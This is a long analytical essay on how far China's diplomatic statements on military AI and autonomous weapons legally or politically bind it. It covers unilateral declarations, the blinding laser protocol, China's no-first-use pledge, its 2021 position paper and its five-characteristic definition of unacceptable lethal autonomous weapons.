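# What China's diplomatic positions on military AI commit it to

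## What turns a diplomatic statement into a commitment?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting surveillance footage to choosing targets. Governments argue most about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. China is a leading developer of AI and has one of the world's largest armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since 2016, China has published papers on military AI, voted on United Nations resolutions, and endorsed some international declarations but not others, and its president, Xi Jinping, has discussed the subject with two American presidents.

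How far China's statements on military AI bind it depends on whether the wording creates a duty, who has that duty, and whether anyone could tell if China broke it. News reports tend to skip these details.

### The forms a state's word can take

A treaty is an agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. Its parties must perform it in good faith even if their preferences change or their domestic law conflicts with it. Under the rules described in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a state that breaches a treaty owes reparation. An injured state may pursue its claim through diplomacy or any dispute procedure both states have accepted, and it may take proportionate countermeasures.

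A political commitment is a promise between states that they do not intend to be legally binding. If one state breaks it, the others can protest or withdraw their own cooperation, but they have no legal claim. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, whose signatories specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

A state that votes for a UN General Assembly resolution is only backing a recommendation, because the Assembly has no formal legislative power. But Abbott and colleagues point out that repeated declarations can shape what states expect of one another and can contribute over years to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them legally required.

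A position paper sets out a government's views, often for a conference, and may contain no promises. A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. Two governments can publish different readouts of the same meeting, which matters when the readouts are the only record of what the leaders agreed.

That leaves the unilateral declaration, in which one state announces what it will or will not do. Most such announcements are only policy, but a few are legally binding. A Chinese position paper or a remark by Xi could bind China without a treaty only if it were one of those few.

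### When a state binds itself by speaking

The leading case concerns French nuclear tests. France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1972. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. France refused to appear and, by Australia's account, ran two more series of tests after the Court told it to avoid fallout on Australian territory.

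During 1974 French officials began to announce an end to atmospheric nuclear tests. On 8 June the president's office stated in a communiqué that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. A note to New Zealand two days later added the hedge that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had made clear this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when somebody remarked that he had left out the hedge, he agreed.

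In Australia's case against France over atmospheric nuclear tests, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that a declaration binds the state that makes it if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. The declaration can be spoken or written, and no other state need accept it, answer it or offer anything in return. The Court treated the French president's public statements that the tests would end as acts of the French state because of his office. Together with his ministers' statements, they formed a single undertaking, which France could not drop at will. Australia's attorney-general had told the Australian Senate in September 1974 that the French foreign minister's version, given in a speech at the UN, fell "far short of an undertaking". The Court disagreed, found that Australia had obtained what it had sued for, and closed the case without deciding whether the tests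 had been illegal. It reasoned the same way in the parallel *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974).

The Court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action call for a restrictive reading, so not every firm sentence at a press conference becomes legally binding. Three of the nine judges in the majority also expressly declined to endorse the reasoning. The facts were unusually favourable to finding a commitment, because the case concerned one identifiable activity with a fixed end point, and the plaintiff had asked for exactly this assurance in its lawsuit.

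In 2006 the International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts that works to codify international law, distilled the case law into ten Guiding Principles. A unilateral declaration binds a state only if four things hold:

- The state makes it publicly.
- The speaker has authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically; other officials may have it within their own field.
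- The terms are clear and specific.
- The declaration shows a will to be bound, which lawyers infer from its content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states.

Doubts about a declaration's scope are resolved in favour of the state that made it. The state may not arbitrarily revoke a declaration that passes these tests. It may still withdraw the declaration if circumstances have changed fundamentally, but whether it may do so also depends on how far others have relied on it.

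Few declarations meet the test for a legally binding commitment. The International Law Commission cites later cases involving Nicaragua and Mali in which the International Court of Justice found no legal undertaking in the statements before it, and it advises particular caution with statements that have no specific addressee. A position paper for a UN conference usually has none. If it urges that "countries should" act in some way, it recommends conduct to all countries, and a lawyer would struggle to show that the government that wrote it had made a promise.

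### Six questions

Legal force is only one part of assessing a commitment. Abbott and colleagues proposed a scale with three dimensions, each a matter of degree. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds states. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or inspectorates, to interpret and apply the rule.

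The dimensions vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act is not legally binding but is moderately precise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, which the article lists as an example of vague treaty language. The least precise rules are those under which nobody can determine whether conduct complies. Vagueness does more damage between states than within them because there is seldom a court to settle what a rule means, so the governments it is supposed to restrain interpret it for themselves.

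Each dimension yields two practical questions. For obligation, they are what legal form the statement takes and who owes the duty. For precision, they are what act is required and how the terms are defined. For delegation, they are how a breach would be detected and what consequences would follow. The fit with delegation is loose, because a satellite company can expose a breach without any treaty body, and a rival can retaliate without a tribunal. The scale also deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is. A binding and precise rule may forbid very little, so the question about the required act must also cover how much the rule demands.

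1. **Legal form.** Is the text a treaty, a binding unilateral declaration, a political commitment or a statement of opinion?
2. **Who is bound.** Does it place a duty on China, on all states, on companies, or on nobody in particular?
3. **The act.** What must that party do, or refrain from doing?
4. **Definitions.** Do the key terms separate permitted conduct from forbidden conduct?
5. **Detection.** Could outsiders find out about a breach?
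6. **Consequence.** What would follow one?

### A treaty rule: blinding laser weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with a short general text and a set of protocols that each ban or restrict a particular kind of weapon. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that China deposited its ratification in April 1982. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

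The protocol on blinding lasers nearly failed for that reason. Doswald-Beck (1996), who took part in the negotiations as a member of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), described them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol. It reversed its policy three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, after a critical report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. China had said only that the conference should concentrate on landmines. That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, had been marketing a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet advertised the laser's power "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Once the talks began, China said it was ready to negotiate, and it pressed for a tighter rule on one point. It objected to a German draft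 that banned only ordering the use of lasers to blind, because the ban would not cover a soldier acting on his own initiative. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

The protocol on blinding lasers is clearly a treaty. It entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to an ICRC release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), and China deposited its ratification that November. It binds each state that has accepted it, along with that state's forces. At first it was unclear whether the protocol applied to civil wars, because the article on scope was lost in a separate dispute over landmines. An amendment to the convention, which China ratified in 2003, settled that the protocol does apply to them.

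Which acts a commitment covers depends on its verbs. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) makes it unlawful "to employ" the weapons, and the parties "shall not transfer" them to any state or non-state entity. When they use other lasers, such as rangefinders, they "shall take all feasible precautions" against blinding people permanently, including by training their troops. The protocol does not prohibit developing, producing, stockpiling or possessing blinding laser weapons. The omission was deliberate. Ten states wanted a ban on production, but four objected that it would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. Doswald-Beck reports that the chairman shared their doubts.

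The definitions are tight by the standards of arms control. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. Negotiators added the wording about combat functions because France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any dual-purpose weapon. Permanent blindness means irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to acuity below 20/200, where the victim cannot see at 20 feet what a healthy eye sees at 200. An eye specialist warned the delegates that this scale measures blurring and is poorly suited to laser injuries, which destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept the figure because there was no other internationally recognised one.

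Article 3 of the protocol on blinding laser weapons leaves a gap by exempting blinding that is incidental to the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. RSIS (2018), a Singapore school of international studies, described a device of the kind this exemption protects, a laser on a Chinese battle tank that dazzles enemy rangefinders and target designators. Doswald-Beck argued that the exemption cannot excuse firing at a soldier with binoculars, because the beam injures the soldier without damaging the binoculars.

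The protocol provides for no inspections, so detecting a violation depends on luck. Austria proposed a modest article requiring the parties to consult each other about problems, and India supported it, but the conference ran out of time. A blinded soldier would be some evidence of a violation, but proving that engineers designed the weapon to blind would require access to their files. An injured state could claim reparation under general international law, but the protocol names no court to hear the claim.

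In December 2015 the official newspaper PLA Daily reported that China had been updating its "home-made blinding laser weapons". The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, called this an apparent violation and quoted a worried State Department official. But the protocol's wording prohibits only using such weapons in combat or transferring them, so owning them does not breach it. Updating them is hard to reconcile with the final declaration of the 1995 conference, in which the parties recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers. However, that statement is a political commitment and sets no date.

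### A unilateral policy: no first use of nuclear weapons

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In its 2019 defence white paper, China stated that it "is always committed to a nuclear policy of no first use", at any time and in any circumstances (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*, 2019). It restated the policy in November 2025, in its first white paper on arms control in twenty years.

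Whether the promise is legally binding is open to argument. It is public, categorical and decades old, and China has addressed it to the whole world, as France did with its announcements, so a court following the French precedent might find that China intended to be bound. But Beijing calls it a "policy", a word governments use for things they may change, and any doubt about the scope of a commitment calls for a restrictive reading. Another precedent also weighs against a binding commitment. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council, including China, made statements about their nuclear weapons to the Conference on Disarmament. States without such weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked in a footnote that the content of the statements supported their doubts.

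China's own diplomacy supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In July 2024, according to a text carried by the Pan-African News Wire (2025), it again asked the nuclear-weapon states to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use or issue a political statement to that effect. The request shows that Beijing sees a difference between a treaty and a statement and would settle for a statement. It does not prove that China considers itself legally free to drop its own pledge, because a state may want a treaty in order to bind the others. It is safer to read the pledge as a policy, though there is a respectable but untested case that it has legal force.

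The pledge binds only China and does not depend on other states doing anything in return. It forbids one grave act. Its wording is clear in most situations, but it does not settle whether China could launch while an enemy's missiles were still in the air. A breach would be unmistakable once it happened, but until then outsiders have to infer China's intentions from its changing hardware. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reported a US intelligence allegation that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. More missiles are compatible with the pledge, but they would also be useful to a government that meant to abandon it. A breach would lead to nuclear retaliation or a wider war, and a legal claim would hardly matter by comparison.

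The nuclear pledge is legally weaker than the laser protocol, but it is a much bigger promise because keeping it would rule out one way of starting a nuclear war. The protocol is binding law, but it covers only a narrow class of weapon that no army has shown much need for.

### Where China has spoken about military AI

Much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed them since 2017. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but states dispute the definition. The group works by consensus, so it cannot recommend anything that China, Russia or the United States rejects. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which could take up the group's work, was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh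 CCW Review Conference* page.

The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, open to every UN member. It decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are separate from the UN. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse or decline.

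The Chinese texts and decisions that call for the six questions are these:

- **2016 and 2018:** position papers on autonomous weapons, for the CCW
- **2021:** position paper on military uses of AI
- **2022:** working paper on autonomous weapons, for the Group of Governmental Experts
- **2023, 2024 and 2026:** decisions to endorse or decline the three REAIM texts
- **From 2023:** votes on autonomous weapons and military AI in the First Committee
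- **November 2024:** statement by Xi and President Joe Biden on AI and nuclear weapons
- **November 2025:** the arms control white paper, which, as Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, noted, extends China's arms control agenda to AI
- **2026:** readouts of Xi's summits with President Donald Trump
- **November 2026:** China's position at the Seventh Review Conference

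## What does China's 2021 position paper on military AI require of anyone?

On 13 December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on military AI as a whole to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. He called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. NATO had already adopted an AI strategy that October, and a Pentagon unit had issued guidelines on responsible AI in November, as Zhu (2021) noted in *The Challenges of AI Militarisation and Sino-American Cooperation in Response*, a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

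The Chinese paper covers every military use of AI, including autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the 2021 text as a working paper, the same category as the Red Cross and Holy See submissions to the same conference. Delegations submit working papers for discussion, and nobody signs or votes on them.

### Who should do what

The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is less than a thousand words long. After a preamble, it lists what China "calls for" under eight headings.

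| Heading | Subject and verb | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | "countries, especially major countries, need to" | Develop and use military AI prudently; refrain from seeking absolute military advantage; prevent miscalculation and escalation |
| Military policy | "countries need to bear in mind"; "we oppose" | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony; China opposes using an AI advantage to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security |
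| Law and ethics | "countries need to" | Observe national or regional ethical norms; ensure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law; try to reduce collateral casualties; prevent misuse |
| Technical safety | "countries need to"; weapon systems "must be" | Make AI more reliable and manageable; keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control; make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time; restrict military use of AI data |
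| Research and development | "countries need to" | Show more self-restraint; provide "necessary" human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life; treat humans as finally responsible; train operators |
| Risk management | "countries need to"; "countries should" | Regulate by tier and category; avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences; study risks and limit proliferation |
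| Rule-making | "countries need to" | Hold talks and work towards a universal international regime |
| International cooperation | "developed countries should"; "we need to" | Help developing countries govern AI; oppose ideological dividing lines and remove barriers to technology |

China names itself in only two sentences of the paper's body, one welcoming cooperation from governments, companies and others, and one introducing the list. The closest it comes to describing its own conduct is "we oppose", under military policy. A government can oppose something without promising not to do it, although it would look hypocritical if it did.

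The other requests are addressed to "countries", or to developed countries in the case of aid. China is a major country, so by implication it is recommending this conduct to itself as well. That still falls far short of a binding unilateral declaration. The paper is public and Li may well have had authority to speak for China on disarmament, but the wording is not specific and does not express a will to be bound. Chinese officials did not present it as a pledge either. The day after Li submitted it, a foreign ministry spokesman said it aimed to advocate a concept, "smart for good", according to CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021). In its working paper on autonomous weapons the next year, China (2022) said the position paper "put forward proposals".

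The position paper uses mostly mild verbs, and "need to" is by far the most common. "Shall", the usual word for a duty in a treaty, appears once, in the sentence about starting wars. It follows "need to bear in mind" there, so strictly speaking countries only have to remember the rule. "Must" appears three times, all under technical safety, and none of those sentences identifies who must act. *China to Regulate Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on the Chinese law website China Justice Observer, says that countries "shall refrain" from seeking absolute military advantage, but the official English uses "need to". A reader who knew only the summary would take the paper for something closer to a draft treaty.

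The UN lists the 2021 paper only in English, so that is the wording other delegations had. China restated the paper in an April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which it published in both English and Chinese. The two versions differ in strength. The English proposes "establishing clear guidelines", which sounds like drafting rules, while the Chinese has *zhidao sixiang*, "guiding thought", which is much looser. The English sentence on human control also contains a "must" that is missing from the Chinese. But the Chinese is firmer when it introduces the first five points as China's "specific positions", where the English has "we would like to suggest".

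The Chinese and English versions of a working paper that China submitted to the CCW in November 2025 differ more. The Chinese version describes the convention as a platform for "regulating" military uses of technology related to autonomous weapons, while the English version describes it as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options" (China, 2025). None of these differences turns advice to all countries into a promise by China.

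### Could a state break it?

One way to test a rule is to describe conduct that would plainly violate it. The paper's most specific clauses cover military advantage, human control, responsibility and research, and violations are much easier to describe for some of them than for others.

"Seeking absolute military advantage" describes both a state's motive and the degree of its advantage, and the paper provides no way to measure either. If a state deployed a hundred thousand AI-guided drones against a neighbour that had none, its advantage would be overwhelming, but it could reply that it was only strengthening its "legitimate defense capabilities", which the paper accepts under the next heading. A clear breach would require something like a government announcing that it wanted a lead so great that no rival could ever defend itself, because no number of weapons would prove a breach on its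 own.

Human control is easier to test, at least in extreme cases. If a state connected its radars to missile batteries, let software choose the targets and fire, and gave no officer a way to stop it, no sensible reading of "human control" would cover the system. But few armies would want such a system, and governments argue about much less extreme weapons. For example, a commander might send a drone into a chosen area to attack any tank it detects, and jamming might then cut its radio link. A government could call that human control because the commander picked the place, time and kind of target. Nobody could suspend the drone after the link failed, but the paper calls only for "efforts" to ensure suspension, and a government could say that fitting the radio was an effort.

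*The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarised the position paper and, in the same issue, an article from the PLA's website on drones in naval operations. The article called for drones that could act independently if they lost contact with other forces. This is hard to reconcile with suspension "at any time", but the word "efforts" in the position paper leaves room for it. The article is commentary by individuals, so it does not show what the PLA had decided to build.

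The related request for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life is even looser. People design, test, buy and deploy every weapon, so there is always some interaction. The paper calls for what is "necessary" given the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics, and each state judges that for itself, so it is hard to name a weapon that would fail to meet the request.

The clause on responsibility rules out more. If an AI-guided strike destroyed a hospital and the government that ordered it publicly blamed the software and said no person would answer for it, that would plainly and visibly breach the principle that humans bear final responsibility. A state with no procedure for investigating such a strike would also fall short, since the paper calls for an accountability mechanism. But the paper does not specify which human should be responsible, or for what. A government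 could satisfy the clause by blaming the most junior operator, without holding responsible the commander who chose the weapon or the company that built it.

Under the research clause, countries are to "enhance self-restraint" in AI research and development. The clause doesn't list forbidden projects, cap spending or set a baseline, so it is hard to think of anything that would breach it. Even a government that doubled its budget could say it had held back from spending more.

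Li had made more concrete proposals fifteen months earlier, in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. *Statement by China's Disarmament Ambassador Li Song at the Plenary of 8 September* (Li, 2020) called for an authoritative international mechanism to assess the military prospects and risks of new technologies, including AI. It also called for codes of conduct for scientists and a system of export controls open to all countries. These proposals were more concrete because outsiders can check whether a mechanism exists, and scientists can break a code. The 2021 paper mentions neither the mechanism nor the codes, and asks countries to study the risks of AI and restrain themselves.

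Some of the other clauses add little to what states must already do. An invasion led by AI-guided drones would clearly breach the clause against using AI to start a war, but the UN Charter already forbids aggression with any weapon. Under the law and ethics heading, the paper calls on states to observe "national or regional" ethical norms, which lets each government set its own standard.

### What the paper leaves out

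The paper does not describe China's own practice, including how the PLA keeps people in control of its weapons and whether China has adopted the tiered regulation the paper recommends. Apart from the sentence about starting wars, it bans no weapon or use of AI. It does not define "human control" or "relevant weapon systems", or set a limit on how independently a machine may act. It requires no reporting or inspections and sets no deadlines.

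China has been much more exact in other fields. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) declares that China "unconditionally undertakes" not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. That sentence names China as the party making the promise. On chemical weapons, the white paper reports that China had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other party to the treaty. On biological weapons, China favours negotiating a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". China also claims credit for leading work on two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms with the other four recognised nuclear powers.

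Comparing the AI paper with the chemical weapons treaty is a little unfair, because states negotiated the treaty for years before inspections began, and software is harder to count than gas canisters. But nothing about the technology prevented China from including a sentence about its own conduct or defining a term.

China also holds in the white paper that each state should disclose information about its nuclear weapons voluntarily, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is of most practical value in present conditions. This view may help explain the silence. If Chinese officials think the same way about AI, they may regard a position paper as a form of transparency in itself. Other governments are unlikely to be satisfied with that, because they want to know what the PLA has deployed.

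### Empty words or a useful first text?

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the position paper as "gibberish", mainly because it did not mention restricting autonomous weapons. The article overlooked the paper's sentence on human control, which a defender would quote. But that sentence is a weak defense, because a state that may decide for itself what counts as control can build an autonomous weapon and declare that the officer who switched it on controls it. The critics' best argument is that the paper plainly rules out only conduct that few armies want or that is already illegal, and leaves open nearly everything that governments dispute.

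Some critics have focused on China's motives, but these do not settle what the position paper requires, because a government can make a real promise for selfish reasons. The Next Web quoted Megha Pardhi, a research analyst, who thought that Beijing wanted to "be seen as a responsible state" and might fear that it could not catch up with its rivals. Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* also said that Beijing wanted to look responsible, and it interpreted the position paper to mean that countries should "perhaps eschew" weaponising AI. The position paper does not go that far, since it accepts that countries will go on "developing advanced weapon systems".

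The first point in the paper's favour is that China now had an official text on the subject. China Daily's editorial *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021) presented it as a Chinese effort to lead international security governance, as one would expect from a state newspaper. Zhu argued more practically that if Beijing and Washington opened an official dialogue on military AI, they could compare the paper with the Pentagon's ethical principles and guidelines and explain to each other what they meant. He also suggested that Chinese and American scholars draw up a joint glossary of AI terms, modelled on an earlier one for nuclear security, which would in effect supply some of the definitions that the paper lacks.

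Critics can also quote a published principle back at the government that published it, and the record since 2021 gives the favourable reading some support. *Jointly Regulate the Development of Military AI Applications* (Ministry of National Defense, 2023) reports that in November 2023 a Defence Ministry spokesman cited China's position papers to the UN and spoke of keeping weapon systems "forever" under human control. Critics of the PLA can therefore quote the Defence Ministry as well as diplomats. But the spokesman offered only China's willingness to talk to others and seek consensus on how to maintain that control.

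By March 2026 the ministry was using the same ideas to criticize the United States. A journalist asked another spokesman about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI, and about the American military's use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. His reply, in the Ministry of National Defense's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. A government that says this about a rival will find it awkward to defend a similar system of its own. But Washington can answer that its officers remain in control, and Beijing could say the same if accused, because there is no agreed meaning of control. The critics are right about what the 2021 paper requires, but it is still useful as a text to quote and discuss, even if no one has accepted a duty under it.

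### What China repeated, sharpened and dropped

China has never withdrawn the 2021 paper, and its CCW working paper of November 2025 still cited it as part of "China's proposal" for regulating military AI. The individual requests in the 2021 paper have had different outcomes.

China has continued to use versions of the phrase about absolute advantage. When he presented the paper, Li said that China itself opposed the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. The April 2025 submission repeated the request to all countries and added that they should not undermine one another's legitimate security interests. The November 2025 white paper uses a similar phrase to accuse "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". It adds that this country left two missile treaties and is building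 the Golden Dome missile defence system, so it can only be the United States. Used this way, the idea serves more to criticise the United States than to restrain China.

Xi restated China's position in October 2023, when he announced the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, a general programme for governing AI. In its sentence on military AI, the Initiative asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using it. That sentence doesn't mention weapons or who should control them, although a later passage asks developers to keep AI in general under human control. The Initiative asks for less on military AI than any of the other texts, even though Xi was the speaker best placed to bind China. It also revises the 2021 objection to using an AI advantage against other countries' sovereignty. The new version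 concerns propaganda, disinformation and interference in domestic affairs, and no longer mentions territorial security.

The April 2025 submission restored human control of weapons and final human responsibility. It left out the request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which was the closest the 2021 paper came to an engineering requirement. It also left out human-machine interaction over the weapon's life cycle and the restriction on military use of data. In June 2026 China's next disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This is broader than the 2021 wording, but the English version uses "should" instead of "must" and control is still undefined.

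China's April 2025 submission does not repeat the 2021 request for self-restraint in research, and it insists that measures against risk should not hinder innovation. Six months later, China raised restraint again at the First Committee, in a speech that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The Chinese text argues that countries should show restraint in developing AI weapon systems. This is more specific than the 2021 clause because it concerns weapons rather than AI research in general, but it still gives no way to tell whether a country is showing restraint.

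The 2025 submission added one request that outsiders could partly check. It asked all countries to establish and improve domestic laws and regulations, "based on their national conditions", and to refine their ethical guidelines. A researcher can look for a published law, though a government without one could cite national conditions. The request did not gain legal force by appearing in a UN document. China wrote the submission for the Secretary-General's report, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), which summarised states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions".

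The white paper gave the subject more prominence. Mokry pointed out that, unlike its 1995 and 2005 predecessors, it has a full chapter on emerging fields, covering AI, outer space, cyberspace and technology controls.

### Verdict on the six questions

1. **Legal form.** A statement of opinion, which does not amount even to a political commitment.
2. **Who is bound.** Nobody. The requests go to "countries", and so to China only by implication.
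3. **The act.** Mostly attitudes and efforts. The firmest requests are to keep weapons under human control and hold humans responsible.
4. **Definitions.** None.
5. **Detection.** Outsiders would notice a government that publicly refused to hold anyone responsible for an AI-guided attack. For most of the other requests, even full access to a state's programmes would not settle whether it had complied.
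6. **Consequence.** Embarrassment, if critics could make the charge stick. No state would have a legal claim.

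## Which autonomous weapons has China offered to ban?

China has gone further on autonomous weapons than on military AI in general by proposing a treaty against some of them. In April 2018 it called for a ban at a meeting where the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council rejected any new law. But China has listed five characteristics of the weapons it would ban, and probably no army has a weapon with all five.

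### How the proposal changed between 2016 and 2022

In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China supported a "legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, for mostly humanitarian reasons. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, held that they could not judge whether harm to civilians was proportionate, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. It argued that states' own legal reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because the reviews vary from country to country and their findings are not binding. Until there was a solution, China asked states to use the weapons with caution and to prevent indiscriminate use against civilians, which the law of armed conflict already forbids.

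The 2016 paper did not specify which weapons the protocol would cover. China wanted states to agree on a definition first. It also wanted a strict description of the human role, and refused to accept "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'" instead. The American government favours the first phrase, and campaigners for a ban favour the second.

In April 2018, China offered its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons in a paper for the Group of Governmental Experts. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, noted that the paper listed five characteristics of these weapons but left out China's earlier support for a binding protocol. But a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.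 The delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only".

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked the Chinese delegation to explain. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018) records the delegation's answer that China supported banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. The campaign still added China to its list of states calling for a ban, which grew to 26 that week. The list can mislead because the campaign wanted to ban any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control, a far larger class than the one China had just described.

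In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China asked states to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The five characteristics that China had used in 2018 to describe all lethal autonomous weapons now described only the unacceptable ones, and China left the general definition for later.

China's view of autonomous weapons had also softened. In 2016 it wrote that they "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians", and made no exceptions. In 2022 it called them a possible "tool to maintain national security" as well as a humanitarian concern, and accepted that a highly autonomous weapon could comply with the law.

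China's offer of a treaty also became more tentative. In 2016 China said it "supports" a protocol, but in 2022 it said the international community "could consider" working towards one. More recently it has said that it supports negotiating a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, takes this to mean after states agree on definitions and scope (*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Lieber Institute, 2026).

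### The five characteristics

The first characteristic is lethality, which China explains as "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". This excludes drones used only for surveillance or jamming radios. It also seems to exclude a robot armed only to injure people, which is odd, since the treaty China takes as its model covers blinding lasers.

The second is autonomy, meaning "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of a task. Because of the word "entire", a weapon no longer fits if an officer approves even a single target halfway through. The wording also leaves open when the task begins. Somebody has to switch on every weapon, and if that counts as intervention, no weapon is autonomous. China presumably means that the task begins after activation, but it did not write this down.

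The third characteristic is "impossibility for termination", meaning that once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation". A weapon with a working off switch therefore falls outside China's definition, even if nobody could press the switch in time. The ICRC (2019) asked for more, saying that human supervision requires, among other things, enough time to intervene and a communication link or physical control for doing so. It added that supervision doesn't solve every problem, because people tend to trust automated systems too much and lose track of what is going on.

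The fourth characteristic is indiscriminate killing, meaning that the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This describes a machine that makes no attempt to choose its targets. A weapon that tries to pick out soldiers but often hits civilians by mistake does choose, though badly, so its owner could say that it lacks this characteristic.

The last characteristic is evolution, meaning that the device learns on its own by interacting with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". Such a weapon keeps changing after it enters service, whereas engineers can freeze other software after training and testing it, so that it behaves in the field as it did in the tests. The change must also exceed human expectations, but China does not say whose. A developer who had predicted dramatic improvement could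 argue that nothing exceeded expectations. A commenter on *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, asked how this criterion would apply to software with an external memory, which can adapt without retraining.

China conceded some of this. It encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, since the technology was still developing.

### Does a weapon need all five?

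China has proposed a legal instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons "with all of the five characteristics" it lists as unacceptable, so a weapon with only four of them would fall outside the ban. In the paragraph before that proposal, China introduced the list as open-ended, writing that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to the following".

If every item on the list is a requirement, the phrase "not limited to" doesn't bring in more weapons, because adding a sixth requirement would make the class smaller. A better argument for a wider reading is that China wrote only that weapons with all five "clearly" pose significant humanitarian risks, so weapons with three or four might pose them too. However, China did not propose a treaty against those weapons.

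Mako also treats the five as cumulative, and reports that China kept the threshold unchanged in the expert group's 2025 sessions. A translation error is unlikely to explain the wording. Although the July version of China (2022) is labelled "Unofficial Translation", the UN issued the paper in August with the same words, and only in English.

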